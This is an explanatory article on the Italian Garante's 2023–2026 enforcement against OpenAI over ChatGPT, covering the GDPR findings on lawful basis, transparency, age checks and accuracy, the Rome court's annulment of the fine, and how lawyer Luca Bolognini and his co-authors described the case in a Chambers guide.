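# Luca Bolognini on the Italian data protection authority's actions against ChatGPT

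## What did the Garante do about ChatGPT, and where has Bolognini commented on it?

Luca Bolognini is an Italian privacy and data protection lawyer. He is a founding partner of the law firm ICT Legal Consulting and has been president of the Italian Institute for Privacy and Data Valorisation since 2008. According to his Legal 500 directory profile, *Luca Bolognini*, whose text his firm supplied, he belongs to the Rome bar, co-chairs the expert board of Europrivacy (a scheme that certifies compliance with EU data protection law) and co-founded the Privacy Symposium, a conference in Venice. He and Enrico Pelino directed a commentary on European and Italian privacy law, which reached its second edition in 2024. ICT Legal Consulting advises companies on data protection and, according to The Legal 500's *Data privacy and data protection in Italy*, on compliance with AI rules.

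Bolognini has commented on the case of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. At the end of 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

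### The GDPR and the Garante's powers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law on the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Every such use needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets an organisation use data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Bolognini and three colleagues point out in the Italian chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, that the organisation does this weighing itself, though an authority or a court may later challenge the result. The GDPR also entitles people to a privacy notice, which tells them how and why an organisation uses their data. With some exceptions,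 this applies even when the organisation got the data from somebody else.

Each EU country has at least one authority that enforces these rules. The Garante can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand documents, and inspect systems and databases. It can then limit or forbid the processing and impose fines. The ordinary procedure takes time. The Garante's staff notify the company of the alleged breaches, the company has 30 days to submit a written defence and ask for a hearing, and the Garante's board then decides. A company that disagrees can challenge the decision in an ordinary court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The next step is an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

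In cross-border cases, the one-stop-shop rule gives the lead to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no European headquarters in March 2023, so the Garante could proceed without waiting for a lead authority in another country.

Bolognini and his co-authors count more than 484 enforcement actions published by the Garante by the end of 2024, totaling about 302 million euros. Only Spain's authority had issued more, with at least 826 totaling about 98 million euros. The Garante had also used an immediate limitation on processing before 2023. In January 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl in Sicily, it imposed one on TikTok for all users whose age the platform could not establish with certainty.

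### From the data breach to the Rome court

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' messages and payment information. The Garante recounts in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that closed its own proceedings, that it learned of the breach from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative. Ten days after the breach, it issued order no. 112, a temporary limitation that required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, while the investigation was still under way. Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, signed the order alone as a matter of urgency, without waiting for the board. The order's reasoning, which a Bocconi University article on the lessons of the episode describes as brief, began with the lack of information for users and for the people whose data OpenAI had collected.

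The order concerned data and let OpenAI decide how to comply, though the press called it a ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI complied by cutting off users in Italy, and VareseNews (2023) reported that by 1 April the company was refunding its Italian subscribers.

The Garante's board met OpenAI's management on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April the company wrote to offer its cooperation and ask the Garante to revoke the limitation. In order no. 114, the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met a list of conditions, including a fuller privacy notice, a different account of its lawful basis and a check on users' ages. In a statement, the Garante gave the company until 30 April to comply. The investigation was to continue whatever OpenAI did, so the April order settled only whether Italians could use the service in the meantime.

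ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI had sent the Garante a note describing its changes, and in the announcement that VelvetMag (2023) quoted, the authority credited the company with more transparency and more rights for European users and non-users. Non-users' rights matter because the text OpenAI used to train ChatGPT may include information about people who have never used it.

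Nine months later, in January 2024, the Garante moved to formal charges, but said only that the evidence could amount to one or more breaches of the GDPR. OpenAI had 30 days to reply. The company said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024), "We believe our practices align with GDPR and other privacy laws."

Decision no. 755 is dated 2 November 2024, but the Garante announced it only on 20 December. The announcement (2024) gave the two main consequences, a fine of 15 million euros and a six-month information campaign, which OpenAI was to run across various media at its own expense. The campaign was meant to explain how the company collects personal data to train its models and what people can do about it, including how to opt out. OpenAI had 30 days to pay the fine and 60 days to submit a plan for the campaign. Because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation,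 the one-stop shop now applied, and the Garante sent the file to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

OpenAI appealed in time and asked for the annulment of the fine, among other parts of the Garante's decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, explains that the court annulled the decision because the Garante had lost its competence over the case once OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland.

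### Bolognini's comments

Bolognini's only known public comment on these events is in the Italian chapter of the Chambers guide, last updated on 11 March 2025. He wrote both of the chapter's texts with his ICT Legal Consulting colleagues Paolo Balboni, Davide Baldini and Nicolò Maria Salvi.

In the first, "Law and Practice", Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025) answer a fixed set of questions about Italian data protection law. They discuss OpenAI under the question about fines, in a short passage on the breaches, the penalty and the handover to Ireland, and mention it again in a remark on litigation. The second, "Trends and Developments", is a freer essay. In a survey of the Garante's work on AI, Balboni and colleagues give the case several paragraphs, between the 20 million euro fine against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the authority's inquiry into web scraping. This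 is the only place where the four trace the case from March 2023 through the limitation, the return of the service and the final decision.

The chapter is limited evidence of what Bolognini thinks. He signed its account of the case, but no passage is attributed to a single author, so readers cannot tell which sentences he drafted or whether he would have put any of them differently on his own.

A Chambers guide helps foreign lawyers compare countries' laws and learn what the authorities have been doing, and it rarely discusses whether an authority was right. Most of the sentences on OpenAI therefore report the findings of the Garante (the "GPDP" in the guide), several of them with phrases such as "according to the GPDP" or "the GPDP also noted". A reader who took all these findings as Bolognini's own opinions would attribute to him much that he and his colleagues were only reporting. They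 occasionally give their own view, as when they call the proceeding one of the most significant of 2024, but such remarks are few and mostly concern the importance of the case.

The four write that the Garante "lifted the ban" in April 2023. "Ban" is closer to a technical term here than to the complaint about heavy-handedness it might suggest in a newspaper, because elsewhere in the essay they use it for the general power that the GDPR gives to every authority.

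The two texts also differ in some details. "Law and Practice" places the end of the investigation in December 2024 and names three kinds of breach, while "Trends and Developments" dates the decision to 2 November and lists five. "Law and Practice" has the Irish authority taking over violations that began before OpenAI opened its headquarters in Ireland and were still going on, whereas "Trends and Developments" has it looking into "any further" infringements. These differences are minor, and the gap between decision and announcement explains the dates. But they suggest that both texts are summaries for busy readers, and it would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording of either.

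Neither text mentions the data breach of 20 March 2023, the president's signing of the first order alone, the formal charges of January 2024 or OpenAI's appeal. Neither could cover the court rulings, because the last update, in March 2025, came ten days before the court suspended the decision and a year before it annulled the decision. The four were therefore describing a fine that still stood, and their comments are not a reaction to the judgment.

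Bolognini had co-written a similar guide a year earlier, in *Data Protection & Cybersecurity*, a Legal 500 publication from May 2024 (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2024). Asked what changes they expected in 2024 and 2025, he and his co-authors predicted that authorities would watch AI, biometric data and children's data more closely. The answers to the first eight questions do not name ChatGPT or OpenAI, although the temporary limitation was by then more than a year old and the formal charges had been public for three months. The prediction is too general to count as a comment on the case.

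Searches found no comment by Bolognini from April 2023, when the argument over the order was at its height, or on the annulment of March 2026. Searches of Radio Radicale, a station that broadcasts and archives Italian political and legal debate, and searches on his institute and his firm also found nothing on the case, apart from the chapter itself. No comment is known from January 2024 or from the weeks around the announcement of the fine, December 2024 to January 2025, but the searches did not cover those two periods. They also left out Agenda Digitale, Il Sole 24 Ore, Key4biz and Formiche, four Italian outlets where a privacy lawyer might well have written about the case. Bolognini has published in Il Sole 24 Ore before and speaks regularly on radio and television, so an article or interview from the weeks around the fine may exist.

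## What does Bolognini say about lawful basis, transparency and age checks?

In the Chambers chapter, Bolognini and his co-authors do not dispute any of the Garante's findings on lawful basis, transparency or age checks. The closest statement by Bolognini alone is a general remark from February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law. According to Diocesi di Cremona's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2019), he believed that protecting personal data would come to mean dealing with algorithms, automated decisions and AI.

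The chapter does not always match the Garante's own decisions. In decision no. 755, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante upheld five of six charges and passed the sixth, on accuracy, to the Irish authority.

| Charge | Garante, decision no. 755 | "Law and Practice" | "Trends and Developments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawful basis identified in time | Upheld | Listed, in different terms | Listed |
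| Inadequate privacy notice | Upheld | Listed | Listed |
| No age checks | Upheld in part | Listed | Listed |
| Information campaign not run as ordered | Upheld | Not listed | Listed |
| Data breach not notified to the Garante | Upheld | Not listed | Not listed |
| False statements about real people | Sent to Ireland, no fine | Not listed | Listed as a reason for the fine |

Both of the chapter's lists are introduced with a form of the word "include", so an omission is not in itself a mistake.

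### Lawful basis

OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT on data from the web and on its users' conversations. It told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large collection of text from the open web. It then used the conversations to fine-tune the models.

The condition on lawful basis in the April 2023 order covered only users' data. The Garante told OpenAI to remove every reference to the performance of a contract and to rely on either consent or legitimate interest. It did not explain its objection to contract, but the likely reason is that a company relying on a contract must show that it objectively needs the data to perform it, and ChatGPT can answer a question without later being trained on the conversation. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, though the Garante kept the power to review that choice.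 Bolognini and his co-authors do not mention this condition.

In November 2024, the authority found that OpenAI had not settled on a legal basis before it started using the data. This is narrower than finding that OpenAI had no right to use the data. A company has no valid basis if none of the GDPR's six grounds fits what it does. But even if one fits, a company that works out its justification after it starts has broken the rules, because it must choose a basis beforehand and be able to prove that it did.

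According to the Garante, OpenAI could not prove that it had identified a lawful basis before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI said it began documenting its legitimate interest with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The copy it gave the Garante in November 2023, at the authority's request, was undated.

OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it at launch because ChatGPT was a free research preview, and that EU law became relevant only once people in Europe had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante answered that the company's intention to offer a service was decisive, and that a free, easy-to-use website open to the whole world showed that intention. It dated the breach to the day of the launch, although OpenAI had started training its models earlier.

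The Garante took no position on whether legitimate interest can justify the training. OpenAI was still relying on legitimate interest when it set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the question passed to the Irish data protection authority. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, has given them general considerations for judging when a developer of AI models may rely on legitimate interest.

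The chapter's two texts, both by Balboni and the same three colleagues, describe the finding differently. "Trends and Developments" says that OpenAI processed data "without having previously identified a suitable legal basis". That is close to the decision, and "previously" captures the point about timing. "Law and Practice" says that OpenAI processed data "without a proper legal basis", which sounds like a finding that no basis was valid. A foreign lawyer who read only that sentence might conclude that the Garante had ruled out legitimate interest for training AI. The wording is understandable, because the Garante did find that OpenAI had breached Article 6, on lawful bases, and a one-line summary leaves little room for the distinction.

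The chapter's account of Clearview AI gives a clear example of an invalid lawful basis. Like OpenAI, Clearview relied on legitimate interest. According to the chapter, this was unsuitable for biometric data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless a specific exception applies. Writing its assessment earlier would not have fixed Clearview's problem, though it might have fixed OpenAI's.

In their general account of legitimate interest, Bolognini and his co-authors note that the organisation must actually need the data and that the balancing test should give particular attention to children's rights. They add that the impact assessment the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data must come before the processing and describe any legitimate interest. They do not connect this rule to OpenAI's first draft of such an assessment, which dates from almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. Nor do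 they apply the balancing test to ChatGPT, so it is unclear from the chapter whether Bolognini thinks legitimate interest can support the training of a language model.

### Transparency

The Garante examined the privacy notice of 14 March 2023, which was in force when the authority issued the temporary limitation. OpenAI had published it only in English, even for minors, and had placed the link where people signing up could not read the notice before entering their data. The notice covered only the data that people provide by using the service, so it did not inform people who had never used ChatGPT but whose names were on web pages that OpenAI had collected.

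It also told users little about training. It listed purposes, such as improving the services and conducting research, without explaining which data served which purpose. OpenAI argued that these phrases covered training, and that since the launch a pop-up had warned users that its trainers might review their conversations. The Garante answered that people would not readily take "improving" a service to mean training a generative model. It welcomed the pop-up as an addition but said the information belonged in the notice.

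To show that it had informed non-users, OpenAI cited more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications since 2016, some of which described its use of public web data. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for them. It added that this defence was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's success was unexpected, since a small research organisation could hardly expect the general public to read its papers.

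The Garante based this finding on Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR, which is odd because Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects directly from the person. For data scraped from the web, one would expect Article 14, which has an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Bolognini and his co-authors list that exception in their general account of privacy notices, but do not discuss whether it might have helped OpenAI.

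The notice also affected the right to object. People may object when an organisation relies on legitimate interest, but they can hardly do so if they don't know that it does. In April 2023 the Garante therefore required OpenAI to provide tools that would let both users and non-users object to training. Users could already opt out by writing to OpenAI's support staff from the launch, and through an online form from February 2023. Non-users had no such option until the Garante intervened, as OpenAI confirmed at its hearing in April 2024.

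In "Trends and Developments", Bolognini and his co-authors report that the information was incomplete for users and for the people whose data went into training, and that those people had no easy way to exercise their rights of access, rectification and objection. Their later list of infringements singles out the failure to explain the use of data for training. They cover the main points but leave out the English-only text and the position of the link.

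"Law and Practice" mentions only "a lack of transparency towards users", which leaves out non-users, the larger group. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but considered that the training data might concern the entire Italian population. It thought non-users had the least reason to expect that OpenAI was using their data.

The April order gave OpenAI until 15 May 2023 to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante. By that date OpenAI had placed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in La Repubblica, bought space in the print editions of La Repubblica and La Stampa, and put up a page on its website. It also proposed making a video with the Garante.

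Three days later the Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national radio and television, but in June the Garante called OpenAI's plans for newspapers and television below expectations and refused to lend its logo to the campaign. OpenAI later said that there had been a misunderstanding and that it had no marketing department at the time. The Garante treated the matter as a failure to obey an order. Balboni and colleagues describe it as a failure to run the campaign "in the way prescribed", which is accurate because OpenAI did run a campaign of sorts.

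### Age checks

Before the temporary limitation, anyone could open a ChatGPT account without giving an age. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, but the company checked neither.

In April 2023, the Garante set OpenAI two conditions on age checks. Before the service could return, OpenAI had to add an age gate that would turn away minors based on the age they declared. It also had to submit a plan by 31 May for age verification, to take effect by 30 September. The verification had to keep out children under 13, as well as older minors whose parents had not agreed.

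By 28 April, OpenAI had the age gate in place. New users had to enter a date of birth, and the system refused anyone who gave an age below 13. Those between 13 and 17 had to confirm that a parent had consented. Existing users made similar declarations. A child under 13 could still get through by entering a false date. The gate was looser than the wording of the condition, which would have excluded all minors, but the Garante let the service return and later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour.

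Age verification took much longer. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, AI tools and credit card checks. The Garante replied in June that OpenAI had to choose for itself by September. On 29 September OpenAI announced that it would use an outside company, Yoti, and by November, after a short trial, it had chosen three methods for users in Italy. They could take a selfie from which Yoti estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a small temporary charge on a credit card. Yoti would give OpenAI only the result and a session number.

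"Trends and Developments" does not distinguish the age gate from age verification. It says the measures behind ChatGPT's return on 28 April included "implementing adequate age-verification systems". On that date OpenAI had only the age gate, and its plan for verification was not due for another month. The sentence is probably a loose summary of the Garante's reasons for letting ChatGPT return. Elsewhere, Bolognini and his three co-authors correctly report that the Garante required a suitable age verification system and that effective checks were missing at the launch.

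The legal reasoning behind the finding is also more technical than the chapter suggests. "Law and Practice" says that the lack of checks "exposed minors to inappropriate content". The Garante raised that risk in its charges, but its decision focused on contracts. OpenAI relied on a contract with each user as its legal basis for providing the service, which is a separate issue from training. Its terms required a parent's permission for a minor's contract to be valid, and without any age check OpenAI could not show that its contracts with younger users were valid.

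By the same reasoning, the Garante dropped one of its charges against OpenAI. The charge was under Article 8, on children's consent to online services, and OpenAI was not relying on consent to provide ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that it had accepted the two conditions voluntarily. The Garante replied that the lack of a common European standard did not excuse a company from making a reasonable effort. Bolognini and his co-authors discuss neither the contract argument nor OpenAI's defence.

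They write that the ChatGPT case "underscores, once again," the authority's attention to children's data, which they illustrated earlier in the essay with the Garante's 2021 action against TikTok. After the Garante limited TikTok's use of data, they write, the company promised to remove the accounts of children under 13, run an information campaign, add a button for reporting underage users, write a clearer privacy notice for minors and double its Italian content moderators.

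The list also includes the "employment of an AI-based system to verify age", but TikTok undertook only to evaluate further the use of AI for this purpose, according to the Garante's press release of 3 February 2021 (quoted in Il Foglio, 2023). The chapter therefore overstates how far the age checks had progressed in both cases. The comparison is still a good one, because the Garante asked both companies to do more about users who lie about their age, and in both cases the more reliable checks were still to come when it relented.

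### Accuracy and the data breach

ChatGPT produces text by predicting likely words, and its output sometimes includes false statements about real people. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. In April 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased.

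OpenAI argued that it had warned users about errors since the launch and that no language model can be fully accurate. When someone reported a false statement, it tried to correct the model, and if that failed, it blocked the person's information from the answers. The Garante cited a European task force on ChatGPT, which had concluded in May 2024 that users are likely to take the answers as fact. The task force considered warnings helpful but said they do not release the company from its duty of accuracy.

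The Garante held that it had no power to rule on the accuracy charge because it considered the problem a continuing one, still unresolved when OpenAI established itself in Ireland in February 2024. The provision on accuracy is not among the articles for which it imposed the fine, but is named in the instruction to send the file to Dublin.

In "Trends and Developments", Balboni and colleagues nevertheless list the "violation of the accuracy principle" among the infringements that determined the fine. This is the clearest error in their account, because it presents an open question as settled. "Law and Practice" does not repeat it. Chiara (2025) makes the same mistake in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, a report in a data protection law journal, and also lists the Article 8 charge, which the Garante had dropped, as a violation.

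The four also write that the Garante "interestingly" noted the false answers, and that word is one of the few in the passage that are their own. They do not say whether a rule requiring accurate data suits a system that predicts words.

The Garante made a separate finding about the breach of 20 March 2023. A company must normally report such an incident to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI reported it to the Irish authority on 23 March and assumed that the other authorities would hear of it from there. The Garante held that OpenAI, which then had no establishment in the EU, should have notified every authority whose residents the incident affected. The users potentially affected included 440 in Italy. The order to pay cites Article 32, on security, while the reasoning cites Article 33, on notification. Bolognini and his co-authors do not mention this infringement in either text,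 perhaps because the Garante itself rated its gravity as low.

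## Does Bolognini think the ban and the fine were proportionate?

Searches have found no statement by Bolognini on whether the temporary limitation was urgent or proportionate, or whether 15 million euros was the right sum. The 2025 chapter gives no verdict either. It uses "proportionality" only in discussing the extra time a company may get to prepare its defence and the impact assessment required before high-risk uses of data.

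### What the chapter supports

In "Trends and Developments", Balboni and colleagues write that the case highlights the GDPR's potential to regulate "specific aspects" of generative AI and the Garante's "willingness to lead the way". "Law and Practice" similarly says, in its answer on litigation, that the Garante is "seeking to stay ahead of other European authorities" and imposing fines that influence what companies do.

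These remarks sound approving, but they concern the Garante's initiative, not whether its measures were proportionate. In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it suits a legitimate aim, if nothing milder would achieve that aim, and if the burden is not excessive for what it achieves. Bolognini could have written the sentence about leading the way even if he thought the limitation excessive, because an authority can be the first in Europe to act and still go too far.

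For the limitation, the hard part of the proportionality test is whether a milder measure would have worked. The Chambers chapter describes several milder measures, including an October 2023 case in which the Garante only reprimanded someone whose home cameras filmed a public park, because that person had promptly turned the camera towards the front door. In November 2024 it warned the newspaper publisher Gedi about a deal to share its archives with OpenAI. With ChatGPT, the Garante could have started by setting conditions and a deadline, as it later did in April 2023, and left the service running in the meantime. But OpenAI wrote to offer its cooperation only after the limitation had taken effect, so a milder measure might have achieved less. Bolognini and his co-authors do not compare the cases.

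They report that the fine "considered OpenAI's co-operative approach" and the measures the company had already put in place. The GDPR requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Article 83 lists what an authority must weigh, including the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and how far the company cooperated. The ceiling for the most serious breaches is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

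The chapter connects only one of these factors, cooperation, with OpenAI's fine. It does not give a starting figure, the size of any reduction or OpenAI's turnover, so a reader cannot reconstruct the calculation. A fine reduced for cooperation may still be too high or too low to be proportionate.

The chapter's totals work out at about 620,000 euros per published enforcement action, so OpenAI's fine was about 24 times the average. It was smaller than the fines for Clearview AI (20 million euros) and the telecoms company TIM (27.8 million euros). But the average covers cases against everyone from multinationals to an employer who paid 20,000 euros over video surveillance, so it is little help in judging the right sum for OpenAI.

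### The Italian debate over the order

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. According to Futurism's *AI Italiano*, which draws on Reuters, he told the Foreign Press Association in Rome that many young people, companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work, and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it.

The loss to users is relevant to proportionality, but a useful service can still break the law. Salvini also assumed that other countries would leave ChatGPT alone. Decode39's *Why Italy's ChatGPT ban might be replicated across Europe* reports that the legal scholar Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich expected Italy to lead the way for the rest of Europe. The article notes that the Garante's two main concerns, data handling and the protection of minors, fall under laws that European countries share. Other authorities did open proceedings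 against OpenAI over the same matters, though they later passed them to Ireland.

Zeno-Zencovich's view resembles the chapter's phrase about leading the way. But he defended the order days after the Garante issued it, whereas Bolognini and his co-authors surveyed two years of enforcement for foreign lawyers.

The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) argued in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that critics had misdescribed the order, since the Garante had temporarily limited the processing of data and had not blocked the service. She stressed the Garante's objections on transparency and legal basis. On this view, the Garante stopped an unlawful use of data.

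Her description is legally correct, but it does not fully answer Salvini. ChatGPT cannot reply to a user in Italy without processing that user's messages, which often contain personal data, so OpenAI probably could not have obeyed immediately and kept the service open. Anyone assessing whether the order was proportionate would therefore have to count the four weeks without ChatGPT among its drawbacks.

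Lucio Scudiero, a lawyer, warned in Il Foglio that stricter age checks would require more AI and complicate data handling, so a measure meant to protect privacy might intrude on it.

Scudiero's objection applies more to the April 2023 conditions than to the limitation itself, and only to some kinds of age check. The credit card check that OpenAI later chose as one option does not have to involve AI, and Yoti was to pass on very little data. The objection still has some merit, because someone has to process the selfie or identity document, and adults have to prove their age too.

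Two law professors, Giusella Finocchiaro and Oreste Pollicino, warned that if each national authority acts alone, a company may face different demands in different countries over the same service. The reply is that the Garante had no lead authority to wait for, and waiting for all the other authorities to agree would have left Italians' data unprotected. This justifies acting alone at the start, but it is a weaker reason to continue alone once a lead authority exists.

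A later academic paper, *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, calls the ban flawed regulation because the authorities did not account for the technical features that distinguish generative AI. That criticism applies best to the demand for accuracy, since a language model has no simple record to correct. But the Garante had allowed for this by accepting erasure as an alternative to correction. The demands for a clear privacy notice and a documented legal basis depend much less on how the model works.

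Bolognini and his co-authors discuss none of these arguments in the chapter. They mention that the "saga" attracted widespread public attention in Italy and Europe, but not that some of it was hostile.

### Why the file went to Ireland

The GDPR deals with fragmentation through the one-stop shop, in which a lead authority is the company's single point of contact and adopts the binding decisions in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. Where there is no lead authority, as in March 2023, each national authority can act for the people in its territory.

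OpenAI told the court in Rome that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the temporary limitation. But registering a subsidiary is not enough for the one-stop shop to apply. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, and both sides accepted that it was the lead authority from then on.

The Garante's proceedings were already under way by 15 February 2024, as it had notified OpenAI of the charges on 26 January. It then divided the case, keeping the breaches it considered complete before 15 February and sending Ireland those it considered ongoing.

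Balboni and colleagues say the referral to Ireland was made "in compliance with" the one-stop-shop rule, but they do not discuss whether the Garante was entitled to keep the rest of the case. A court decided OpenAI's appeal on that question a year after the chapter was last updated.

### The Rome judgment

OpenAI appealed to the court on ten grounds. The first two concerned the Garante's competence. In the next six, OpenAI challenged the application of the GDPR from the day of ChatGPT's launch and the individual findings. It argued in the ninth that the fine and its amount were unlawful and unfair, and in the tenth it challenged the information campaign, partly as disproportionate. OpenAI also asked the court to reduce the fine if it did not annul it.

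The court could therefore have ruled on proportionality, but did not need to. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld the first ground, annulled decision no. 755 and did not examine the other nine grounds.

The Garante had argued that the law in force when a breach is completed determines who may punish it. On this view, the one-stop shop could not apply because OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time of the breaches. OpenAI replied that what mattered was the date of the final decision, November 2024, by which time Ireland's regulator had been the lead authority for more than eight months.

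The judge, Damiana Colla, agreed with OpenAI. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment during an investigation, so she relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. According to that opinion, any pending case then passes to the new lead authority, and only a final decision permanently settles which authority is competent. The opinion is not legally binding, but she treated it as authoritative guidance.

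The Garante pointed out that the same opinion describes its subject as mainly continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a long-running breach is more likely to overlap with a company's move. She also objected that the Garante's distinction would make competence depend on the nature of each breach, so a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to decide. The distinction could also split one case between two authorities, as happened here.

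The GDPR lets another authority act despite the one-stop shop in purely local cases, through urgent provisional measures, and in cases that the lead authority declines to handle. Colla found that none of these exceptions applied to the fine.

The appeal concerned only decision no. 755, and the judgment contains no criticism of the temporary limitation. Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the formal proceedings in January 2024, before Ireland took the lead. The proportionality of both the limitation and the fine remains undecided.

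A day after the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the court had overturned the substance of the Garante's decision, but the court's reasons do not support that. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga emphasised in June 2026 that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is fair as far as the money is concerned, because OpenAI no longer has to pay the fine or run the campaign. The court also released the guarantee for the full 15 million euros that OpenAI had to provide to get the fine suspended in 2025. But the court neither confirmed nor refuted the Garante's findings on lawful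 basis, transparency and age checks.

The judgment can now be appealed only to the Court of Cassation, and it is unclear whether the Garante has done so. According to a notice on the Garante's website, the removal of decision no. 755 is temporary, which leaves that possibility open. Bolognini is not known to have commented on the judgment.

### The Enel Energia fine

"Law and Practice" had already reported, directly after its passage on OpenAI, that the same court annulled a "notable" fine the Garante had imposed on the energy supplier Enel Energia. Bolognini and his co-authors write that the court did so because of procedural shortcomings, particularly over deadlines. They do not give the amount, but the reason for the annulment suggests it was about 26.5 million euros.

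As GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* explains, the dispute was over a 120-day limit for notifying a company of the charges. The Rome court counted from when the Garante received the last answers to its questions, and found that the Garante had acted too late. The court also criticised the investigation, which had lasted about two and a half years.

The Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in 2025. It agreed that missing the 120-day limit invalidates a fine, but held that the time starts only when the Garante notifies the charges. The preliminary investigation has no such deadline. The chapter's account of the annulment is therefore out of date. In September 2025, the Rome court rejected a challenge to a separate fine of more than 79 million euros on Enel Energia, according to Garante Privacy's *Telemarketing*, which lists a further appeal as pending.

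The law on the Garante's deadlines is still unsettled. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Siri case report privacy guarantor sanction out of time* covers a ruling in which the Court of Cassation let stand a judgment against the Garante for missing a twelve-month limit. In July 2026, however, the same court rejected a publisher's argument that the Garante had lost its power to impose a 2,000 euro fine by taking a year and ten months to handle a complaint (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). It acknowledged that courts had not always agreed on such questions.

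Like the Enel Energia annulment, the OpenAI judgment was procedural and did not clear the company. But it concerned whether the Garante was the right authority to act, while the Enel Energia case concerned when the Garante acted. None of OpenAI's ten grounds, as the court summarises them, concerned a missed deadline. The company received the charges 67 days after sending its last answers on 20 November 2023, which would have been in time even on the Rome court's strict reading of the 120-day limit.

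The Court of Cassation's reading might have caused the Garante more trouble, since 281 days passed between the charges and the decision. GALA doubts that this reading fits the Garante's own rules, which also allow 18 months for a decision. The Court adopted the reading only after OpenAI had appealed.

To keep the OpenAI case, the Garante would have had to bring the charges earlier. If it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, it would have stayed competent despite the later recognition of OpenAI's Irish establishment. But it notified the charges so late that OpenAI's 30 days to reply had not run out by then.
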